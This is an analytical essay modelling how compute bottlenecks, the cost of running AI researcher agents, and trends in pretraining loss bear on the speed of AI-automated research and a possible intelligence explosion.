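Davidson thinks that the exact value of ρ within his range makes little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold, but it seems to matter earlier. In the table, 900 times the labour makes research 10 times as fast at ρ = −0.2 and 30 times as fast at ρ = 0.

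In 2025 Davidson put the chance of an explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10 to 40 per cent, defining an explosion as a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute within a year, without more hardware. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, who has studied how research effort turns into software progress, gives about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo gives more than 50 per cent. Their question allows for new chips, so their figures aren't directly comparable with Davidson's.

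### More experiments from the same chips

Davidson's remaining reply is that better algorithms can reduce the compute needed for experiments, which is what research needs chips for. If they halve the compute that an experiment takes, the same chips can run twice as many.

Let A be software efficiency, starting at 1. Suppose a rise in A increases both the number of experiments and the number of AI researchers that the chips can run. The formula becomes

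Y = [α(AK)^ρ + (1 − α)(AL)^ρ]^(1/ρ) = A × [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The cap now rises in step with A. Whether progress accelerates then depends on whether r is above 1, and σ no longer matters. If this is right, Epoch AI's argument fails even if the factory estimate applies perfectly to AI.

One weakness is that A, the efficiency of software, may not be the same for experiments and AI researchers. Experiments mostly train models, whereas AI researchers are finished models being run. A way to run finished models with less compute would therefore allow more researchers but not many more experiments. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two, is below 1, the input that grows more slowly eventually limits how fast research can go.

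A sceptic can also reply that only near-frontier experiments count, meaning trials close in size to the laboratory's largest training runs. If each trial uses 1 per cent of its compute, for instance, the laboratory can run only 100 at a time. Better algorithms make each trial more informative about powerful models, but they don't increase the number that can run at once.

A laboratory could avoid this limit for a while by keeping its models at the same level of ability and training them with less and less compute. It could then run more experiments on them and use the compute it saved to run more AI researchers. Its models would not get smarter, at least until it decided to use the accumulated efficiency to take a bigger step.

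Davidson answers that small experiments may predict large ones. If a trial at a thousandth of full size reliably predicts the full-size result, a laboratory can run a thousand trials with the compute needed for one full-size trial. Henry Josephson, in a guest article for Epoch AI, calls this a key crux of the debate and concludes that the algorithms that help most at large scale take the most compute to find and test.

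Davidson also points out that over about ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments. If those experiments had been essential, he argues, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it did not.

That argument has two weaknesses. First, laboratories were also hiring quickly, and when researchers are scarce, hiring more of them can make up for running fewer experiments even if σ is below 1. The cap would appear only once labour was plentiful. Second, the world's total compute is a poor guide to what the leading laboratories could do. OpenAI spent ten times as much on R&D compute in 2024 as on its final training runs, so it could have run many large trials.

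### When funding sets the pace again

If a cap exists, automation makes chips more valuable to research. In the formula with α at 0.5, 1 per cent more experiment compute speeds up research today by about 0.5 per cent. After a 900-fold rise in labour, the gain is 0.94 per cent if ρ is −0.4 and 0.8 per cent if ρ is −0.2. Even with no cap, at ρ = 0, it stays at 0.5 per cent. If there is a cap and money can still buy chips, a funding limit would therefore slow research more after automation than before, contrary to the view that funding stops mattering.

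The effect on growth over time is larger still. Suppose labour is so plentiful that research runs at its cap, and count only the compute that goes to experiments. Then

growth rate of software = today's growth rate × cap × K / A^(1/r)

A^(1/r) appears because ideas get harder to find. If K stays fixed, growth slows as software improves, returning to today's rate once efficiency has risen to cap^r times its starting level.

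Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, take r to be about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research have each grown roughly threefold a year. If r is 1 and the cap is 5.7, software would improve 5.7-fold in about nine months. With a cap of 32, it would improve 32-fold in about eleven months. In both cases, software growth would by then have fallen back to today's rate and would still be falling. At the ordinary rate of progress, the same improvements would take 1.6 and 3.2 years. Epoch AI may have had a calculation like this in mind when it predicted less than a tenfold improvement.

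For software to keep growing at a steady rate after the burst, K has to grow as fast as A^(1/r). This gives

growth rate of software = r × growth rate of experiment compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's forecast used the same rule, but they reached it by leaving researchers out of the model. Here it holds with unlimited researchers. With r at 1, a laboratory whose compute triples each year also triples its software efficiency. If compute growth falls to 1.25-fold a year, as Europe 2031 projects for the world by 2031, software growth falls to 1.25-fold as well. (The r of 1.2 from Davidson and Houlden would be the wrong value to use, since they had already reduced it to allow for fixed hardware.)

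A burst of progress lasting nine to eleven months would end before new data centres could open, but later progress would depend on construction financed before or during the burst.

An opposing argument is that growth in compute doesn't affect whether an explosion happens. Effective compute is software efficiency multiplied by the number of chips, so its growth rate is the sum of their growth rates. An explosion requires that sum to keep rising. If the number of chips grows at a steady percentage rate, it contributes the same amount to the sum every year, so the rise has to come from software.

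The arithmetic is correct, but it shows only whether growth accelerates. If research is at its cap, steadily growing compute won't cause an explosion, though all lasting progress depends on that growth. This would matter a great deal to a company deciding how many chips to order.

Accelerating growth in compute could help cause an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues model loops in which better AI earns more revenue, which buys more chips and data. In their model, growth can then accelerate even when the software loop is too weak to accelerate it alone, though they expect the economic loops to be slower than the software loop. Since laboratories rely on outside money, the strength of the revenue loop also depends on how investors respond to better models.

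### Estimating σ from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate of σ using data from AI laboratories instead of factories. In their model, if σ is above 1, an explosion is possible whenever r is above 1. If σ is exactly 1, r × (1 − α) has to be above 1, which is a harder test. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires software to get so much easier to improve as it advances that human researchers alone could have set one off, which they find fairly implausible. Their analysis holds compute fixed and does not let better algorithms increase the supply of experiments.

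They estimate σ from what laboratories bought as prices changed. Computing became far cheaper between 2014 and 2024, while wages did not. A company that can easily replace labour with compute should have responded by buying much more compute for each employee. If it chooses the cheapest mix each year, then

ln(research compute per employee) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

A σ of 2, for example, means that when compute becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to wages, the company uses about 2 per cent more of it per employee.

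The data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024 and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek in 2023 and 2024. The main regressions use 27 observations, each for one company in one year, although those spans add up to only 25. Whitfill and Wu assembled the inputs as follows:

- **Labour** is total headcount from PitchBook, which doesn't separate researchers from other staff.
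- **Wages** come from company accounts for DeepMind until 2023 and for OpenAI until 2018. For the rest, they used job advertisements, salary websites and news reports, and assumed that salary was 40 per cent of total pay.
- **The price of compute** is the hourly rent of the chips each company was probably using, adjusted for how much computing they do.
- **Training compute** is the total for each company's notable models that year, from Epoch AI's database. If a company released no major model, they reused the previous year's figure.
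- **Research compute** is one-third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024.

The first version of their regression, which counts research compute directly, gives a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which rises to 0.66 after allowing for errors in the data. With a σ that high, labour would easily replace compute, and the speed of research would have no cap. After a 900-fold rise in labour, with α at 0.5, 1 per cent more experiment compute would speed up research by only about 0.02 per cent, so money for experiments would hardly matter. But the same formula implies that research would run about 300 times as fast as today, which is hard to believe when a single large training run takes weeks.

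The second version counts near-frontier experiments:

E = x × research compute / training compute

Here x is how many times smaller than full size a trial can be and still be good enough. If a trial at a thousandth of full size is enough, x is 1,000. This version gives a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 after allowing for errors in the data. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. If σ is 0, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the number of experiments rises with them.

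The two versions give opposite answers because they measure different prices. One uses the price of a unit of computing, which fell steeply. The other uses the price of a near-frontier experiment, which rose faster than wages because the largest training runs grew so fast. In both versions, laboratories spent a growing share of their money on compute. On the first measure, they were replacing labour with compute as it got cheaper, which makes the two substitutes. On the second, they were paying more for experiments they couldn't do without, which makes experiments and labour complements.

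Whitfill and Wu repeated both regressions with other samples and methods. The table gives σ, with ordinary standard errors in brackets.

| Sample or method | Counting compute | Counting near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
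| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages used to isolate the effect of prices | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

The paper describes the results as qualitatively similar in every case. That holds for the right-hand column, but less well for the left. When compute prices are calculated differently, σ falls to 0.89, which is below 1. Taken literally, that value implies a cap of roughly 300 times today's pace of research, though the estimate is also consistent with no cap. The estimate from 2020 onwards is too imprecise to rule out a σ below 1.

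### How far to trust the estimates

Whitfill and Wu advise caution because they have few observations, from only four companies, and much of the variation comes from companies scaling up their training runs. Something else, such as better research methods, could have raised both wages and the use of compute. Their formula also treats all labour as equally good. They don't say firmly which version is right. The first version has better data, but if it were correctly specified, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed the answer.

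The weakest input is the assumption about research compute. Whitfill and Wu set it at a constant one-third of training compute. The second version therefore assumes that each laboratory's supply of near-frontier experiments stayed constant, even though it needs to measure changes in that supply. Whitfill and Wu say that this estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio of research to training compute has changed a lot.

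The level also looks wrong. By Epoch AI's figures for 2024, OpenAI spent nine times as much on R&D compute outside final training runs as on the runs themselves, rather than a third as much. The press report seems to have counted many experiments as training. This 27-fold error would not affect σ if it were the same for every company and year, but that would be surprising because laboratories changed greatly between 2014 and 2024.

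Davidson's point about efficient algorithms also affects the first version. If better software made each experiment cheaper, the true price of experimenting fell faster than the price of chips, and laboratories responded to that fall less strongly than it appears. Correcting for this would bring the estimate of 2.58 closer to 1, but not below it.

A year later, Whitfill and Wu joined Cunningham and colleagues in calling the findings inconclusive. Their 2026 paper proposes better tests. A laboratory could randomly vary how much labour and experiment compute each team gets. This would be expensive, but varying AI labour instead of human labour would cost less. An even cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

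The survey would probably not settle much. With α at 0.5, doubling labour speeds up research by 38 per cent if ρ is −0.4, 41 per cent if ρ is 0, and 47 per cent if σ is 2.58, and no manager can guess precisely enough to distinguish these cases. With ten times the labour, research goes 2.4, 3.2 or 4.6 times as fast, and an experiment might detect those differences. Only AI can supply that much extra labour on demand, so the test with AI researchers, which laboratories could run now, looks like the most useful of the three.

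### What researchers saw in 2026

The speed-ups that laboratories have reported are still too small to reveal a cap. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Dwarkesh Patel, 2026) reports that METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year before, mostly because of AI. If AI caused all of a twofold speed-up, its effect would have to equal that of a fourfold rise in labour at ρ = 0, or a fivefold rise at ρ = −0.4, and outsiders couldn't tell which had occurred. The finding counts against the lowest caps, such as the cap of 2 implied by ρ = −1, though Anthropic's compute was also growing and well-scoped tasks are only part of research.

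Cunningham and colleagues calculate that, for progress to accelerate without more chips or people, each additional point on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities would have to raise AI research productivity by at least 15 per cent. One point is roughly the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain from AI after a rise of 16 points, or about 9 per cent a point. Cunningham and colleagues think even this is very likely too high, but that the gain per point has been rising. If σ is below 1, it should eventually fall again as researchers run short of experiments.

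In a July note on the same work, METR (2026) lists experiments, data, and the compute for training and running models among the possible bottlenecks. It does not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and says it can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Researchers who build models tend to describe a different constraint. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), a September discussion, Dwarkesh Patel asked three of them for the most likely technical reason superintelligence might not have transformed the world by 2036. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines and a co-founder of OpenAI, said that research gets held up wherever models have poor judgment or can't check their own work. A model can write far more code than a person without making a researcher 100 times more productive. Beren Millidge of Zyphra said models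 might do well on every benchmark and still fail to generalise to the real world.

According to 张's Chinese-language report on the discussion, *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, Charlie O'Neill of Baseten distinguished research with a measurable target from open-ended science, where nobody can state the target in advance. His example of open-ended science was Alec Radford's decision at OpenAI to train a model to predict the next word of text, when DeepMind was trying to reach intelligence through games. Optimising an existing method would not have led to next-word prediction.

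These are limits on the quality of AI labour, and more chips would relieve them only indirectly, through better models. They could keep L low enough that a laboratory never approaches its cap. The three researchers still thought a tenfold rise in researchers' productivity within two years was credible. If that meant ten times the research labour on today's chips, progress would be 2.4 times as fast at ρ = −0.4 and 3.2 times as fast at ρ = 0.

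Even these figures may be too high, because in the production function, doubling labour and compute together doubles the pace of research. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that the actual pace may not double, because teams may duplicate one another's work. An investor who paid for twice as many chips and AI researchers might therefore get much less than twice the progress.

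## What it costs to run AI researchers

AI researchers run on the same chips used for experiments and for serving customers, so a laboratory that cannot add chips has to consider how much computation each AI researcher uses.

### Two large runs in 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished 88 hours after the first agents started. The work used about 130 billion output tokens, the word fragments a model writes.

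OpenAI's account gives no cost, but its executives told reporters it was in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The agents used about 300 billion output tokens on all the problems they tried. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that these would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, which works out to $50 per million tokens. At that price, the tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million. The model was unreleased, so its true cost is unknown, and these estimates leave out the text that the agents read.

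If all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, they worked 880,000 agent-hours and each wrote about 148,000 tokens an hour. At public prices, that many tokens cost $7.40, so running one agent continuously for a year would cost about $65,000.

To run its own agents, OpenAI pays rent on chips rather than public prices. Based on the earlier estimates of rent and revenue per megawatt, rent is between a quarter and a little under half of what customers pay. The agent would cost about $16,000–29,000 a year in rent, and all 10,000 would occupy 13 to 24 megawatts. OpenAI had roughly 4 gigawatts by September, so the agents would take up about half a per cent of its fleet.

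In August, Anthropic's agents produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that dozens of agents took 11 days and about six billion output tokens to write it in the proof language Lean. People occasionally commented on priorities but wrote none of the mathematics, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*.

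Anthropic did not publish the cost of this run, but at $50 per million tokens it would be $300,000. If 50 agents worked throughout, each wrote about 450,000 tokens an hour and cost $23 an hour, three times as much as a Navier–Stokes agent. *Model size scaling in 2023–2031* gives a similar figure, about $22 an hour, for agents that Anthropic had assigned to alignment research.

### The cost of one AI worker

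In the August interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel supposed that a gigawatt could sustain roughly a million white-collar AI workers. At a rent of $10–15 billion a year, each worker would cost $10,000–15,000 a year. If the chips would otherwise have served customers at Anthropic's best rate, each would also cost $50,000 a year in lost revenue. Competition between these workers and customers for chips is likely to get worse, because demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them (Sevilla 2026, *Is a compute crunch coming?*).

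Patel did not derive the million, but other estimates can test it. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, from October 2025, calculated that the chips OpenAI used to run its models could do the work of about 7 million people, on tasks the models could already do. The estimate combines two methods:

- **Speed of thought.** A person thinks at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. OpenAI's chips produced about 19 trillion tokens a day, enough for 80 million people.
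- **Tokens per task.** GPT-5 needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens for a software task that takes a person an hour. On this basis the same chips could replace 2.4 to 24 million people.

The 90 per cent range is 400,000 to about 300 million workers. Epoch AI's figures for the size and power draw of OpenAI's fleet imply that these chips drew about 0.54 gigawatts. That works out to 13 million workers per gigawatt, each costing about $1,000 a year. A cruder method, dividing the chips' computing power by that of a human brain, gives only 100,000 workers in total, at $54,000–80,000 each a year.

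In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimated how many agents could run on the AI chips produced from 2025 to 2027. They used projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, a part that limits chip production, to estimate the number of chips, then multiplied it by the number of agents each chip could run. With the best models, the agents would work as many hours a week as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. Since agents can work all 168 hours of the week, that would take 33 to 167 million agents running at once.

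Dylan Patel expected the world to add 30 gigawatts of AI compute in 2026 and 50 in 2027. If it added about 20 in 2025, Li and Bye's chips would draw about 100 gigawatts. Each gigawatt would then run 0.3 to 1.7 million agents. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a post on a personal blog, estimates about 1.5 million per gigawatt.

| Estimate | Unit of labour | Workers per gigawatt | Rent per worker per year |
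|---|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Patel's supposition | Not defined | 1 million | $10,000–15,000 |
| Navier–Stokes run | Agent running nonstop | 0.4–0.8 million | $16,000–29,000 |
| Li and Bye, best models | Agent running nonstop | 0.3–1.7 million | $6,000–45,000 |
| Li and Bye, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Agent running nonstop | 19 million | $500–800 |
| 01.me | Employee working 40 hours a week | 1.5 million | $7,000–10,000 |
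| Epoch AI, GPT-5 | Employee working 8 hours a day | 13 million | $800–1,100 |

The assumption of a million workers is reasonable for the best models of 2026. Cheaper models give far more workers per gigawatt, but weaker agents may be unable to do the hardest parts of research, however many there are.

All these estimates assume that an agent can do the job. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real work from its own office. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, according to its *Our latest work*.

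### If hard research needs more computation

Some problems take far more computation than others. Before working on Navier–Stokes, OpenAI's agents solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. That took nearly 100 agents about 50 hours, or about 5,000 agent-hours. Navier–Stokes took about 180 times as many agent-hours.

Costs vary even more widely. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (Willison, 2026) reports that ten mathematical results each cost OpenAI less than $2,000 at GPT-5.6 Sol's public prices. Anthropic had spent $100,000 finding weaknesses in cryptography. OpenAI did not say how many other problems it tried and failed to solve, so its average cost per result could be much higher.

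If matching one human researcher takes ten or a hundred times more computation than Dwarkesh Patel supposed, the cost rises in proportion:

| Computation per task | Workers per gigawatt | Rent per worker per year |
|---|---|---|
| As supposed | 1 million | $10,000–15,000 |
| 10 times more | 100,000 | $100,000–150,000 |
| 100 times more | 10,000 | $1–1.5 million |

An AI researcher using ten times the computation costs about as much as a software engineer paid $50–75 an hour. At a hundred times the computation, a laboratory would use AI researchers only for work they could do much better or faster than people.

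Using more computation on a task helps only if the model can benefit from it. Tillman (2026) argues in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* that models have recently become better at this. Early reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, improved when they thought for longer, but apparently only up to the longest thinking they had practised in training. A model trained to write at most 100,000 tokens per task gained nothing from writing a million. Some newer models keep improving far past the lengths they saw in training, which Tillman calls compute extrapolation.

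Tillman's baseline is N, the amount of computation per task below which 99 per cent of training took place. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. The slope is the gain beyond N divided by the gain that the earlier trend predicts. If the trend predicts a gain of 10 points from a tenfold increase in computation, a slope of 0.5 means the model gains 5.

If a model's performance improves quickly as a laboratory spends more on running it, and can reach a high level, the laboratory could pay for research that the model could not do at ordinary cost. With enough chips, it could automate some tasks before a better model arrived. Otherwise, it would have to wait until its models could do the same work with less computation.

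Tillman expects extra computation to help most where a model can recognise small steps forward, as in mathematics and cybersecurity. Some AI research is like this, such as making a training program run faster, but researchers may not know for months whether they chose a good research direction. If extra computation doesn't improve those choices, spending more on chips won't automate them. Outsiders can't easily check how far the effect goes, since laboratories don't publish how much computation their models use per task in training.

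### Cheaper workers and more capable ones

Lower costs would let a laboratory run more AI researchers, while greater capability would let each one do more of the work. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, concludes that neither kind of progress can make up for a lack of the other.

In Tadepalli's model, research consists of many tasks. AI can do a share α of them, and only people can do the rest. On the tasks AI can do, each unit of compute produces an amount of work ν, the efficiency. Both depend on the level of AI technology, A:

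share only people can do: 1 − α = A^(−μ)

efficiency: ν = c × A^η

A 1 per cent improvement in technology cuts the human share by about μ per cent, where μ is the capability elasticity. The same improvement raises the work done per unit of compute by about η per cent, where η is the efficiency elasticity, so AI labour gets cheaper. The constant c sets the initial cost of AI labour. If every task needs 100 times more computation, c is 100 times smaller.

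Technology then improves according to

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

where R is total research output and δ is a constant. λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. A software intelligence explosion requires both of these to be above 1:

efficiency returns = λη/β

capability returns = λμ/((1 − τ)β)

τ measures how easily extra work on one task can make up for too little on another. It is below 1, so the tasks that get the least work hold back the rest.

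If AI labour gets cheaper but AI learns no new tasks, people still have to do the remaining tasks, and they become the bottleneck. When τ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.61 (Tadepalli's main value), unlimited AI labour on half the tasks raises research to only about 6 times what people could do alone. If AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks, the limit is about 370 times.

If AI learns new tasks but each unit of its labour still takes as much computing power, a fixed stock of chips supports a fixed amount of AI labour, which the laboratory has to spread over more and more tasks. If that labour equals nine times the human staff, research can never exceed ten times what the staff could do alone, so progress slows as ideas get harder to find.

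The condition doesn't include c or the number of chips. In this model, expensive AI workers or having few chips can make an explosion start slowly, but whether progress eventually accelerates depends instead on how fast costs fall compared with how fast ideas get harder to find.

The efficiency returns are the returns to research, r, applied to the cost of running AI. Tadepalli estimates them by dividing the growth of efficiency (about 2.5-fold a year) by the growth of research staff (about 2.4-fold). The result is 1.07, barely enough to keep progress accelerating.

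The capability returns are harder to estimate because no one has a full list of research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons, which doubled about every 131 days after 2023, and attributes 46 per cent of that growth to software. He then uses the lengths of METR's 96 test tasks as a guide to the lengths of research tasks. On this basis, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that people still do, and the capability returns are 3.45. Real research probably includes more very long projects than METR's tests do. But even with the lowest value Tadepalli considers for the spread of task lengths, the capability returns stay above 1 if nothing else changes.

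Both conditions hold in 49 per cent of simulations that vary the inputs, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. Efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of the simulations. It is also the main unknown, because published estimates of its growth differ about tenfold. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of simulations where efficiency grows slowest, and in 85 per cent of the fifth where it grows fastest.

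"Compute" in this model means only the chips that run AI researchers. Tadepalli says the model leaves out training and experiment compute, so it can't show whether a shortage of either would prevent an explosion. The omission matters because the efficiency estimate comes from years in which experiment compute was growing fast. Davidson and Houlden cut their estimate of returns by a quarter to account for experiment compute no longer growing. The same cut would lower Tadepalli's estimate from 1.07 to about 0.8, which is too low for an explosion.

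### Dividing chips between AI researchers and experiments

Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* takes an extreme view of the trade-off between AI researchers and experiments. It argues that if experiments limit research, a laboratory should run no AI researchers unless their ideas are better than those of its best people, because each chip given to an AI researcher means fewer experiments.

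The production function for research speed gives a less extreme result. Suppose a laboratory has 3,000 human researchers and uses all 3 gigawatts of its research compute for experiments. It can switch some of those chips to running AI researchers, each as good as a human one. The table shows what share of chips to switch for the fastest research, and how much faster research becomes, if compute and labour are equally important (a weight of 0.5 on each). The cap in the middle column is about 6 times today's pace.

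| Computation per task | With a cap (ρ = −0.4) | Without a cap (ρ = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| As supposed | 12% of chips, 3.6 times faster | 50% of chips, 16 times faster |
| 10 times more | 20% of chips, 2.5 times faster | 50% of chips, 5.1 times faster |
| 100 times more | 28% of chips, 1.4 times faster | 45% of chips, 1.7 times faster |

Where AI researchers take little compute to run and experiments are hard to replace, the laboratory keeps most of its chips for experiments. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* similarly projected that a leading laboratory would run about a million AI researchers on 6 per cent of its compute. The comparable figure in the table is 12 per cent of research chips, or about 7 per cent of a whole 5-gigawatt fleet.

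An increase in the computation AI labour needs reduces the research speed-up most when experiments do not cap it. Without that cap, a hundredfold rise in computation per task cuts the speed-up from 16 to 1.7, little more than the laboratory would get with the cap. A laboratory whose research went about one and a half times faster would therefore not know whether experiments or the computation needed for AI labour was holding it back.

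Automation makes chips more valuable if experiments cap the speed of research. Even if they don't, chips become more valuable because AI researchers need them to run. Once AI does nearly all the work, 1 per cent more chips allows 1 per cent more experiments and 1 per cent more AI researchers. Research then speeds up by close to 1 per cent, less whatever is lost to duplicated work, compared with about 0.5 per cent when people do the research.

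### A late start or a slow one?

Cost is unlikely to delay the first AI researchers by much. Even if research needs 100 times more computation than Dwarkesh Patel assumed, the laboratory in the example could match its 3,000 human researchers using 300 megawatts of chips, a tenth of those it uses for research. Renting these chips would cost $3–4.5 billion a year, which Anthropic could afford easily and OpenAI with some difficulty. Epoch AI's office test suggests that AI's limited abilities are currently a bigger obstacle than its cost.

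The computation each AI researcher needs matters much more once research has been automated. For this laboratory, Davidson and Houlden's 900-fold increase in research labour means the equivalent of 2.7 million researchers. At a million AI researchers per gigawatt, they would need 2.7 gigawatts, nearly all the laboratory's research chips. If each needed ten times as much computation, they would need 27 gigawatts. At a hundred times as much, they would need 270 gigawatts, more than the roughly 200 gigawatts of AI compute that Dylan Patel expected the whole world to have at the end of 2028. The laboratory would then have automated its research but would lack the chips for a large jump in speed.

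Falling costs would shorten this slow phase. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, a hundredfold disadvantage would disappear in 22 months. But part of the fall comes from better chips, which a fixed fleet would not get. Dylan Patel said the newest chips do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* finds that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold.

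Tadepalli's estimate of efficiency growth excludes better hardware, so it suits a fixed fleet better. At that rate of 2.5-fold a year, software alone would take about two and a half years to make up for a tenfold disadvantage and five years for a hundredfold one. If the laboratory could also triple its fleet each year, these times would fall to about 14 months and 27 months. AI researchers would shorten all these times by speeding up the work, but at a hundredfold disadvantage the work would at first be only about one and a half times faster. If research turns out to need that much computation, a laboratory that could still finance new chips would pull far ahead of one that could not, even after both had automated their research.

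## OpenAI's 2026 pretraining record as a test

If money were starting to matter less, AI models would be improving faster than laboratories were adding chips. OpenAI published figures in November 2026 that seem to fit this pattern. One of its basic measures of progress had improved about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous three years, while its stock of chips was on course to grow about 2.5-fold, no faster than usual.

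### What OpenAI measured

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before, one token at a time. To calculate it, as Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains, researchers look up the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and then average the logarithms:

loss = −average of ln(probability of the correct token)

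Loss is also called log-perplexity, and lower is better. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that better prediction underlies most advances in AI. He wants laboratories to use loss in setting shared safety limits. He published the losses of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which was kept out of their training. The table uses figures from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and converts each loss into the probability that the model typically gives the correct token.

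| Model | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Level at which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50% |

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's record, leaving out an unreleased OpenAI model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the lines give a speedup of four to ten times, according to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026).

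The sample of code is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape comes partly from how OpenAI measured it. Recent models train more on code, for example, so they may have improved more at predicting code than at predicting other text. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens. If it didn't correct for this change, the earlier progress may look slower than it was.

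Anthropic's loss curve gives some support for the acceleration. Kaplan (2026) published it in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before then while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies used different test data, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable.

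### Seven times faster than a stall

Researchers usually describe loss with a scaling law:

loss = E + B × C^(−γ)

C is the training run's effective compute, including gains from better algorithms. E is a floor that no model can get below, because some of the text is unpredictable. B and γ are constants. It follows that

yearly fall in loss = γ × growth rate of C × (loss − E)

Standard scaling laws predict that when effective compute grows at a steady percentage rate, loss falls by less each year. OpenAI's loss instead fell seven times faster than before, so the growth rate of effective compute must have risen at least sevenfold.

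How surprising that is depends on how normal the earlier years were. OpenAI has not published its values for γ and E, but γ = 0.15 is close to what DeepMind's Chinchilla experiments implied in 2022, and E = 0.5 is a plausible floor. With those values, effective compute per run grew only about 1.4-fold a year before February 2026 and about 23-fold a year afterward. The 1.4-fold figure is as odd as the 23-fold one, because *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of how fast algorithms alone improve, all roughly three- or fourfold a year.

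OpenAI's pretraining had almost stalled. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which was almost three years older, and that the improvement started with GPT-5.3.

Progress looks much less dramatic when averaged over the stall and the recovery. If the model with a loss of 0.76 was the one that solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, effective compute rose about 21-fold in the three and a half years after GPT-4 came out, or 2.4-fold a year. With a loss floor of 0.6 instead of 0.5, it rose about 3.5-fold a year. In both cases, ordinary algorithmic progress that arrived late could explain the whole fall in loss, even if OpenAI had never made its training runs larger.

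### Capability did not jump with loss

A sudden improvement in pretraining should make models more capable, but neither Epoch AI's index of general capabilities nor METR's began rising faster in early 2026. In a research note that Techkoll summarises, METR suggests that models also differ in how well they use extra tokens when they reason. OpenAI's earlier models improved mainly in this use of tokens and its newer ones improved more in pretraining, so total progress may have stayed fairly steady while its source changed.

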